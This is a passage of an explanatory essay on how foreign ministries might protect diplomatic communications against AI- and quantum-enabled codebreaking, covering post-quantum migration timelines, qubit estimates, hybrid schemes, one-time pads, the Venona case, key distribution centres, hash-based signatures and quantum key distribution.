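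Compartments limit each person to the keys and messages they need. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, was able to copy about 250,000 State Department cables, most of which had nothing to do with her work. If each embassy has its own key, a corrupt clerk can expose only one embassy's messages. But analysts then miss connections between documents they can't see together, and an AI assistant becomes less useful for the same reason. A ministry may therefore be tempted to give its assistant the broad access that it denies to its staff.

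AI monitoring could search access records for strange behaviour. Suppose 50,000 people have clearances and five of them are spies. A system that catches 90 percent of spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would list about 500 innocent people and four or five guilty ones. Investigators could manage that list by checking it quietly, but treating all 500 as suspects could create the kind of resentment that recruiters look for. A careful spy who takes only material the job requires them to handle, as Walker did, may never appear on the list.

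Monitoring works best on actions that a machine has to record, such as each signature from a hardware module or each opened mailbox. The State Department caught Storm-0558 through such mailbox records. A monitor that reads messages needs another copy of the plaintext, such as TeleMessage's archive.

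## The move to post-quantum cryptography as a precedent

A ministry that keeps its keys secret can still have its diplomatic cables read if someone breaks the encryption algorithm. It then has to replace that algorithm on every machine in every embassy, preferably before a rival can use the break. Governments are now making such a replacement because a large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Their progress is the best available evidence of how a state would cope if AI broke ML-KEM, one of the new algorithms.

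### Thirty years from warning to standard

Shor published his algorithm in 1994, when quantum computers existed only on paper. NIST didn't ask for replacements until 2016. Cryptographers then attacked the submissions in public for years, and NIST picked its first winners in 2022. In August 2024 it published three standards: ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA (a signature scheme built only from hash functions). The US government plans to finish installing the new algorithms in 2035, 41 years after Shor's paper.

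Part of the delay in adopting post-quantum cryptography was useful. The algorithm SIKE entered NIST's competition in 2017 and researchers broke it in 2022, so a government that had hurried might have adopted it. But replacing an algorithm can take decades even when a successor is ready. Cryptanalysts published a theoretical attack on the hash function SHA-1 in 2005 and a practical one in 2017, and NIST doesn't plan to retire it completely until the end of 2030.

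In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM and expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027. HQC relies on error-correcting codes, so it might survive a break of every lattice method. Unlike McEliece's scheme, it doesn't disguise a secret code as a random one, so the 2026 attacks that rely on detecting that disguise have no obvious target. However, HQC keeps its keys short by building them from repeating blocks much like those in module lattices.

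### How many qubits a break would take

Quantum bits, or qubits, make mistakes. The usual estimates assume that one operation in a thousand goes wrong, but breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes billions of operations without an error. A quantum computer would therefore have to store each reliable "logical" qubit in many physical ones and constantly check them for errors. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the requirement at one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, or hundreds of thousands to millions of physical ones.

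The estimated number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer has fallen quickly. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated 20 million. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, reduced the estimate to under a million without assuming better hardware.

Much of that saving came from arithmetic. Shor's algorithm computes remainders after division by the 2,048-bit key, and people generally assumed that a quantum computer needed at least 2,048 logical qubits to hold one. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed that the algorithm could work with many small remainders instead. If a number below 105 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when you divide it by 3, 5 and 7, it can only be 23. A quantum computer can therefore calculate with the small remainders one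 at a time, without ever storing the whole number. Gidney's version uses thousands of small primes and computes only the leading digits of the result. The number of logical qubits fell from just over 6,000 to about 1,400.

The smaller machine has to run for longer, so the total work is almost the same. Twenty million qubits running for eight hours come to 6.7 million qubit-days, and one million running for a week come to seven million. The reduction in size still matters, because size is the hardest part for engineers.

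Three estimates from 2026 are lower because they assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) relies on more efficient error-correcting codes. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each qubit is stored in a single atom that lasers can move around. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes superconducting circuits designed to make one of the two basic kinds of error very rare. For elliptic curves, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard hardware assumptions.

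| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
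| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | About 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About an hour |

The lowest figures depend on hardware that nobody has built. Webster and colleagues' design needs each qubit to connect to ten others instead of four, and nobody yet has an efficient way to decode the errors in its codes, according to Babbush and colleagues. The figure of 22,593 requires qubits that go about 100 years between errors of the rarer kind, far longer than anyone has measured. If they went only an hour between such errors, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. All three groups include people at companies developing these designs. The two Google estimates, by Gidney and by Babbush and colleagues, are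 a safer guide to what a known type of machine would need.

Today's quantum computers are still far smaller. According to Cain and colleagues, the most advanced processors have at most a few hundred qubits. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms at once but have not computed with them. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, warns that a code-breaking quantum computer may arrive "in the coming decade".

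Babbush and colleagues kept the details of their attack secret and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. Their program tested the secret circuit on 9,000 random inputs, which it derived from a fingerprint of the circuit so that nobody could pick easy ones. The proof shows that the circuit passed and how large it is. The secrecy gained little time, since *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* reports that by June someone had openly published an independent construction that needs comparable resources for the main step.

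### Recording now and reading later

In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, a rival can start recording encrypted messages long before it has a quantum computer to decrypt them. *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (August 2023), a joint warning by the NSA and two other American agencies, raised the possibility. In December 2026, CBS News reports, the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The NSA doesn't appear to have published examples, but the strategy is so cheap that a rival has little reason not to use it. An embassy that sends 100 cables of 10 kilobytes a day produces about 9 gigabytes in 25 years, which fits on a memory stick. If the embassy used the constant-rate link of one megabit a second, the rival would have to store about 99 terabytes, on disks costing a few thousand dollars.

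Intelligence agencies have been this patient before. American codebreakers worked until 1980 on Soviet telegrams that the US Army had collected in the 1940s.

Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo put the resulting problem into one inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Some of the data is at risk if

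*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a ministry begins an eight-year migration at the start of 2027, and its cables must stay secret for 25 years. It sends the last cable under the old encryption at the end of 2034, and that cable must stay secret until the end of 2059. A break at any time in the 33 years after the migration begins would therefore reveal cables that must still be secret. The 25-year requirement is realistic because American rules generally declassify records at that age and let the names of human sources stay secret for much longer.

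The inequality shows whether a break would do any damage, but not how much. The table shows how many years of recorded cables a rival could read while their contents still mattered, under the eight-year migration and under a three-year one.

| Break at the start of | Eight-year migration | Three-year migration |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 25 years' worth | 20 years' worth |
| 2045 | 15 years' worth | 10 years' worth |
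| 2055 | 5 years' worth | None |
| 2060 | None | None |

Finishing the migration five years earlier protects at most five more years' worth of cables, and none that the rival recorded before the migration began. For secrets that must last 25 years, the migration is already late. If a quantum computer arrived in 2035, as the budget office thinks possible, even a ministry that had switched overnight in 2027 would lose 17 years' worth of such cables.

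Signatures are usually less urgent, because learning to forge them later doesn't compromise past exchanges. Firmware is the exception, because if the embassy buys a cipher machine for 20 years of use, the rival has 20 years to learn to forge its updates.

### Deadlines and costs

In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, requires them to use post-quantum key establishment on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It also calls for a rule requiring contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Two days later, the budget office gave agencies until 2035 to convert their remaining systems.

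| Government | Most important systems | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | Key establishment by end-2030, signatures by end-2031 | 2035 |
| US national-security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027, most systems in use by end-2031 | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | 2031, with an inventory and a first plan by 2028 | 2035 |
| European Union | End-2030, with first national steps by end-2026 | 2035, as far as feasible |

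The second row combines NSA guidance from 2024 with the long-standing American goal of 2035. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* notes that the purchasing rule takes effect only 30 days after the NSA's warning of 2 December. The order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 only for key establishment on the most important systems, although the article says it moved the whole deadline. The order doesn't set deadlines for national-security systems, but the NSA must now report to the president every year on their progress.

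In 2024 the White House estimated that moving priority federal systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly 1 percent of what civilian agencies spend on information technology. The estimate leaves out national-security systems and was made before the deadlines were brought forward, so it is probably too low for the whole effort.

The harder part is finding the old algorithms. Many applications and devices come with their own copy of the cryptography, so an agency has to find and update each copy separately. The budget office gives agencies until 2027 to plan and take inventory, before trials and early conversions in 2027 and 2028. It recommends automatic tools that search program code and network traffic for vulnerable algorithms, because people can't search a whole government's systems by hand. Agencies must give priority to replacing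 or shutting down systems that can't run the new methods.

### What has changed so far

The web has adopted post-quantum encryption surprisingly fast. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, measures how many human visitors' connections use it. The share rose from 29 percent at the start of 2025 to 52 percent by early December, according to BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks shaped the internet*. It had passed 65 percent by April 2026, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*, and Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* puts it at 73 percent in December.

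These figures are weak evidence about ministries. A few companies make nearly all browsers and can update them automatically, so when those companies and Cloudflare switched, much of the web switched with them. Nobody can update a government's cipher machines, door locks and payroll servers that way. Studies that count systems instead of traffic also show less progress. The Australian Computer Society cites one in which about a quarter of tested systems offered only the old encryption, and another in which 60 percent still needed an upgrade.

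The web figures also cover only encryption. Signatures are harder to replace, because certificates and long-lived keys connect many organisations that have to change together. The new ML-DSA signatures are also bigger, at 2,420 bytes for the lowest security level compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Cloudflare plans to convert its own systems in stages until 2029. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a company must switch off the old methods after converting, since an attacker could otherwise trick both sides of a connection into using them, as in the Logjam attack.

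### Hybrids

After Anthropic's lattice papers appeared on 30 November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group advised organisations not to pause their move to post-quantum cryptography, because waiting would leave them on older methods that a much smaller quantum computer could break. It told them to choose the highest security level that each application can support. This adds very little overhead, since a public key for ML-KEM-1024 is only 768 bytes longer than one for ML-KEM-512.

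The group also encouraged hybrids. In hybrid key establishment, the embassy and the ministry run two different exchanges. Each exchange produces a secret, and both ends feed the two secrets into a hash function to get the key for the cable. If they combine the secrets properly, a rival that learns only one of them still can't calculate the key. With a hybrid signature, the ministry accepts a cable only if both signatures are valid, so forging one isn't enough.

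In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE, a post-quantum key exchange, together with an elliptic-curve exchange on real web connections. When Castryck and Decru broke SIKE three years later, the elliptic-curve exchange still protected any recorded traffic from those connections.

Most hybrids today combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. This protects against a mathematical shortcut that breaks ML-KEM on ordinary computers, but once the rival has a large quantum computer, security depends on ML-KEM alone. The review group goes further and favours combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, such as ML-KEM and HQC. If each had a one in ten chance of failing within thirty years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be one in a hundred. The failures may not be independent against a superhuman adversary, because an AI that could break one scheme would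 be more likely than average to break the other.

Governments disagree about hybrids. The French and German cybersecurity agencies recommend them, while the NSA accepts ML-KEM alone. Ericsson's *Comments on EU Roadmap on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) reports that Britain now recommends only the new algorithms. OMB permits hybrids but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". The objection has some force, since a second algorithm means more code, and a memory error in either half could leak the whole message. But Ericsson also expected hybrids to become optional as confidence in the new algorithms grew, and that confidence has fallen since November. An embassy that needs a few thousand exchanges a day can easily run a second algorithm in each, if somebody has verified the code for both.

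### Replacing an algorithm quickly

Crypto-agility is the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the systems that use them. If a program's code names one algorithm throughout, every change of algorithm requires a new release. An agile program reads the name from a settings file and passes the work to a library, so an administrator can switch from ML-KEM to HQC by installing the new component and changing a line in that file. The hardware also needs spare memory and processing power for larger keys, and the devices that store keys have to support the new type.

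This flexibility also gives a rival more opportunities for attacks like Logjam. The ministry can prevent them by giving every machine a short list of acceptable methods and removing each one as soon as its security is in doubt.

A broken signature algorithm is also hard to replace safely, because the embassies' machines use it to check the signature on the ministry's new software. A rival who can forge that signature can send them software too. For this reason, the NSA's list includes LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware, as Stern's slides show. These signature schemes rely only on hash functions, so they should keep working if lattice-based schemes are broken.

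Agility is also useless without another algorithm to switch to. The review group wants NIST to prioritize public-key standards based on diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. In the meantime, a ministry could run a drill in which every embassy has to stop using ML-KEM by the end of the week, and count how many succeed.

### Why the next break may be harder to handle

Quantum computers gave governments an unusually easy version of the problem. The attack was public 30 years before the new standards were ready. Designers knew which algorithms would fail, so they could look for others. And the attack needs an enormous machine that nobody has, so governments can watch for progress toward building one.

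An AI-found shortcut may come with none of these advantages. Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE ran on an ordinary computer from the start, and SIKE's users had no time to prepare. A shortcut could also work against ML-KEM, which governments are now installing. In Mosca's inequality, *z* would be unknown, and it could be zero if the rival already has the shortcut. In that case no deadline is early enough, and the ministry can only make *y* as small as possible. If the rival finds a break a year before the ministry does, cutting the replacement time from four years to a month reduces the loss from five years of new cables to 13 months' worth.

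Mathematical attacks often come with some warning too. SHA-1, for example, was broken in practice 12 years after it was broken in theory. The November lattice result may turn out to be a similar warning. But the public sees such warnings only if the people making progress publish their results.

The quantum threat gives less warning than it seems to. Ericsson argued in August 2025 that nobody could build a code-breaking quantum computer unnoticed, because it would take too many resources. Since then, the lowest published estimate of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen about forty-fold, from a million to 23,000, if the new hardware works as its designers hope. The smaller machine might be easier to hide. Much of the reduction came from better mathematics, so someone who only counted qubits in laboratories would have missed most of it. Babbush and colleagues note that researchers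 already use AI to search for better error-correcting codes. A rival with a superhuman AI might therefore need a smaller machine than outsiders expect.

Neither migration protects ciphertext that the rival has already recorded, because re-encrypting the ministry's archive doesn't change the rival's copies. The ministry can only make those copies less useful, by replacing any passwords they contain or moving a source to safety before the rival reads the source's name. It can't withdraw a frank assessment of an ally, or the lowest price it was willing to accept in an ongoing negotiation.

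## Secret communication without public-key encryption

A ministry that replaces ML-KEM with HQC relies on at least one public-key method remaining secure. If none did, as in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, the ministry and its embassy could no longer agree on a key over a line that the rival is tapping. They would have to share secret keys in advance, as governments did for centuries. One of the old methods, the one-time pad, hides a message's contents even from an adversary with unlimited computing power when used correctly, a guarantee that no modern cipher can match.

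### A cipher with nothing to solve

A one-time pad is a list of random numbers, one for each letter of the message. The sender and the receiver each have a copy, use it for one message and destroy it. Suppose the embassy and the ministry share the pad 7, 19, 3, 22, 11, 5. The embassy shifts the letters of ACCEPT forward by these numbers to get HVFAAY, and the ministry shifts them back to recover ACCEPT.

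Now suppose the rival can try every possible pad at once. These are some of its results:

| Pad tried | What HVFAAY becomes |
|---|---|
| 7, 19, 3, 22, 11, 5 | ACCEPT |
| 16, 17, 22, 22, 24, 5 | REJECT |
| 4, 17, 20, 0, 2, 6 | DELAYS |

There are about 309 million possible pads, and each turns HVFAAY into a different string of six letters, so every such string is a possible result. The embassy was equally likely to have any of the pads, so the rival can't tell which result is right. But with AES, usually only one key turns a long ciphertext into sensible text.

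Shannon made this exact in 1949. He called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting a ciphertext *E* never changes the probability of any message *M*. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*M* | *E*) = *P*(*M*) × *P*(*E* | *M*) / *P*(*E*)

so the cipher is perfectly secret if every message is equally likely to produce *E*. The pad passes this test, because whatever the six-letter message is, exactly one pad turns it into HVFAAY. If the rival thought beforehand that there was a 70 percent chance of acceptance, it should still think so. Nothing in the proof depends on the rival's intelligence or computing power, and it would hold even if P equalled NP.

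The same paper shows that perfect secrecy is impossible with a short key. Every message must remain possible to someone who intercepts the ciphertext, and each key decrypts it to only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. Compressing the text first reduces the key needed, but Shannon found that hiding one bit of information always takes at least one bit of key. He thought such systems suitable for "the highest levels of command", or for cases with few possible messages, such as a yes-or-no answer, which needs only one bit of key.

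The pad also has to be truly random. If the embassy makes it by stretching a short key with AES, the result is only as secure as AES.

### What the pad leaves exposed

A one-time pad doesn't reveal tampering. A rival that guesses HVFAAY means ACCEPT can shift its letters by another 17, 2, 7, 0, 13 and 0 places, and the ministry will read REJECT.

Around 1980 Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published a remedy that needs no hardness assumption either. In its simplest form, the two ends share two more secret numbers, *a* and *b*, for each message. The sender treats the message as a number *m* and attaches a tag, the remainder when *a* × *m* + *b* is divided by a large prime. A rival that sees one message and its tag learns one point on a line but nothing about the line's height anywhere else. For a 1,000-word cable, a version of this uses 32 bytes of key and leaves a forger less than one chance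 in 10<sup>35</sup> of success.

The rival can still see when the embassy sends a message and how long it is. Shannon suggested encrypting a blank when there is no message, and a constant-rate link hides traffic the same way. At one megabit a second, this would use up a terabyte of pad in 93 days. The embassy can save pad by filling the gaps with fresh random numbers instead, since nobody without the pad can tell them from ciphertext. The ministry recognises the real messages by their tags.

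A one-time pad does not protect a message if the rival has infected the computer the officer types it on, and the rival could also steal the pad.

### How duplicate pages undid Soviet pads

In the 1940s Soviet clerks encrypted cables by replacing words and phrases with numbers from a codebook, then adding numbers from a one-time pad. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, an NSA history, says that as the German army advanced on Moscow, the organisation that made the KGB's pads produced about 35,000 duplicate pages. It sent the duplicates to users far apart so that the duplication would be harder to exploit.

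American codebreakers called their work on this traffic Venona. Subtracting two messages that used the same page cancelled the pad and left only differences between code numbers. The analysts found such pairs through a second Soviet mistake. Each message included some of its pad's numbers unencrypted, so two messages with the same numbers in the right place had probably used the same page. The analysts then had to reconstruct the codebook, mostly without seeing a copy. In December 1946 they read a message listing scientists working on the atomic bomb. Later messages helped to expose Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg.

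The success rate depended on how many pages had been used twice. According to NSA's *Venona Story*, analysts could read 49 percent of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, 15 percent of those from 1943 and only 1.8 percent of those from 1942, when there was very little duplication. The translations of these messages still mark some passages "unrecoverable" because the Soviet mistake had not affected those passages. A superhuman AI would probably have found the duplicates much faster, but it couldn't have filled those gaps if the pads were truly random.

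Moscow learned of the project from its own agents, including one who worked in the codebreakers' Russian section. According to the NSA history, this knowledge didn't protect messages the Americans already had.

Software could cause the same mistake today. If a technician restores the embassy's computer from a backup, the computer may lose its record of which parts of the pad it has used, and reuse them. The two ends also need a separate pad for each direction, or both might use the same page at once.

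### A terabyte in the diplomatic bag

Soviet one-time pads were printed on paper, which limited the supply. An embassy that exchanges 10 megabytes of text a day uses 3.65 gigabytes of pad a year, so a one-terabyte drive of pad would last more than 250 years. The same drive would encrypt only about 2,200 hours of video at one megabit a second.

A drive holding enough pad for 250 years is also a tempting target, because anyone who copies it can read all the cables it will ever protect. Copying a terabyte takes about half an hour on a fast connection. The ministry would do better to send a year's supply at a time and erase each part after use, though erasing is tricky because flash drives often retain deleted data. It could also send two drives by different couriers and combine their contents with XOR to make the pad, so that a rival that secretly copied one drive would learn nothing about the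 pad.

Many states would still prefer to send keys for AES-256 by courier. Each key is 32 bytes, so enough keys for 100 cables a day over 30 years would take up 35 megabytes. A tamper-resistant chip can store them all and block requests to export them. Each key can encrypt far more data than its own length, including video. The NSA approves AES-256 for every classification level.

The courier doesn't have to bring a new key for every cable. After each cable, both ends can put the key through a hash function to get the next key, then delete the old one. A thief who copies the current key can't use it to read earlier cables, but can calculate every later key until a courier brings a new one. Public-key exchange is better in this respect, because a thief who only listens to a fresh exchange can't work out the new key.

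Unlike the pad, this arrangement depends on there being no undiscovered shortcut for breaking AES. For the few cables that name a source, a ministry could encrypt with the pad and then again with AES, so that a rival would have to both steal the pad and break AES to read them.

### Centres that hand out keys

Couriers can deliver keys to 200 embassies that write only to their ministry. But if 10,000 officials all need to write to one another, each of the nearly 50 million pairs needs its own key.

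A key centre reduces this to 10,000 keys, one for each official. When two officials want to talk, the centre makes a temporary key and sends it to each of them, encrypted with the key it shares with that person. Mobile networks already work in a similar way, with each SIM card holding a secret that the phone company also holds.

The centre can read every conversation, and AI Frontiers points out that it could also forge messages from its users. Keys can also be stolen before they reach the users. In 2015 The Intercept reported, based on Snowden's documents, that British and American spies had broken into the SIM-card maker Gemalto to steal keys on their way to phone companies. Gemalto said the intrusion had probably happened but could not have led to a massive theft of keys.

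AI Frontiers suggests dividing the job among, say, five centres so that three must cooperate to obtain a key. An official could do this by picking the temporary key and splitting it with Shamir's method, using a parabola in place of a straight line. Each centre forwards one point to the recipient. Any three points determine the parabola, while two reveal nothing about the key. With all five points, the recipient can also detect and correct a single false point.

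The centres need different software and staff, because an AI that could break into one could probably break into four identical copies. A small state might also let several allies each run one centre, so that no single ally could read its messages.

### Signatures built from hash functions

Shared keys are a poor way to authenticate software updates. If all 200 embassies checked updates with the same secret key, a rival that captured one embassy's machine could forge updates for the rest. The ministry therefore needs digital signatures, which it can build from a hash function alone, even in Minicrypt.

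Leslie Lamport described the basic method in 1979. To sign one yes-or-no answer, the ministry first picks two random numbers and publishes the hash of each. It later reveals the first number for "yes" or the second for "no", and anyone can check that number against its published hash. A rival would have to reverse the hash function to forge the other answer. To sign a document, the ministry hashes it to 256 bits and signs each bit this way, using 256 pairs of numbers.

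Each set of pairs, like a page of a one-time pad, is safe to use only once. After seeing four documents signed with the same set, a forger would know both numbers in all but about 32 of the pairs. Finding a false document whose hash fits the known numbers would then take only about four billion attempts.

Ralph Merkle solved this by preparing many sets and hashing their public keys in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remained. That hash serves as the public key for all the sets, and 20 levels of hashing give about a million signatures. LMS and XMSS, the schemes on the NSA's list for signing software, work this way. The signing machine must always keep track of which sets it has used. SLH-DSA removes that requirement, but its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes, which is acceptable for a few software updates a year.

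Interest in these schemes grew after Anthropic published its lattice papers. The Block reports that Ethereum researcher Justin Drake urged other blockchains to skip lattice signatures and use hash-based ones.

### Keys made from single photons

Quantum key distribution (QKD) produces a shared key by sending photons, which are particles of light. In the most common version, the embassy sends photons one at a time, each carrying one bit. It encodes the bit either as an upright or flat polarisation or as one of two diagonal polarisations, choosing between these two encodings at random. The ministry also chooses one of the encodings at random to read each photon. If it chooses the one the embassy used, it reads the bit correctly. Otherwise, it gets a random result. The embassy and ministry then announce which encodings they used and keep only the bits where they matched.

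An eavesdropper who measures the photons in transit must also guess the alphabet used for each one. Half the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess disturbs the photon, so the ministry reads the wrong bit half the time. About a quarter of the kept bits would therefore differ between the two ends. If the two ends compare and then discard 100 of these bits, the chance that they see no errors is about one in three trillion.

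The *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, a joint statement by ANSSI (France), BSI (Germany), NLNCSA (the Netherlands) and the Swedish Armed Forces, accepts that in theory QKD is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. But the proof assumes ideal equipment, and researchers have broken real systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the devices. The proof also covers only the key, so if the embassy then uses that key to encrypt messages with AES, their secrecy still depends on AES.

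QKD also cannot show who is at the other end of the fibre. A rival could impersonate each end to the other unless the two ends authenticate their announcements with signatures or a key they already share. Signatures only need to be secure during the exchange, because learning to forge them later would not expose past exchanges. If the ends use a shared key instead, QKD can turn one short couriered key into a continuing supply of one-time pad key, which AES cannot do.

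Distance is a harder problem. Ordinary fibre lets through about one photon in 100 over 100 kilometres, but one in 10<sup>20</sup> over 1,000. A source sending ten billion photons a second over 1,000 kilometres would deliver about one every 300 years. Amplifiers don't help because copying a photon disturbs it. Commercial systems reach about 100 kilometres, so longer routes need a chain of trusted relays, and each relay holds the key in readable form. Satellites can cover longer distances, but most current designs treat the satellite as a trusted relay too.

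NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* criticises quantum key distribution (QKD) because it needs authentication and relays, its equipment is expensive and hard to validate, and anyone who disturbs the fibre can stop the supply of keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre refuses to support QKD for government or military use in *Quantum networking technologies* (2025). It accepts that QKD with pre-shared authentication keys can work in some controlled environments, but says these systems are difficult to scale. Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), based on 38 interviews for the British government, found only research, test and pilot uses of QKD.

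Both agencies recommend post-quantum cryptography instead, which is no use if every public-key method has failed. In that case, the alternative to QKD is a courier carrying keys on a drive. The four European agencies call QKD's bit rates far too low for a one-time pad in most applications. But encrypting 10 megabytes of text a day needs only about 930 bits of key a second, which good equipment can supply over 100 kilometres of fibre. QKD might therefore be useful between two ministries in one city, but a courier would be better for an embassy on another continent.

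### Who could still keep secrets

A foreign ministry is unusually well suited to working without public-key encryption. It has couriers, guarded buildings and a list of posts that rarely changes, and most of its secrets are text. But replacing keys would take much longer. Public-key methods now let two machines agree on a new key in a fraction of a second. Without them, an embassy that suspected someone had copied its keys would have to wait for a courier or use a spare set that the thief might also have copied. A minister's delegation would have to collect its keys before leaving, and an embassy cut off by fighting might run out of keys.

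Companies could protect links between their own offices the same way, and a bank can put a secret key in each customer's card. Strangers would find it much harder to communicate secretly. According to AI Frontiers, users of messaging apps might have to meet and scan a code from each other's phones. Websites would need trusted intermediaries, which governments could order to hand over messages. A ministry that buys supplies or takes advice from private firms would have some of the same problems.

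States have the most trouble communicating secretly with new allies, because two governments with no shared keys can't begin secret talks over a wire, even in a crisis. One of them has to send somebody, or both have to trust a third country that already shares keys with each of them.
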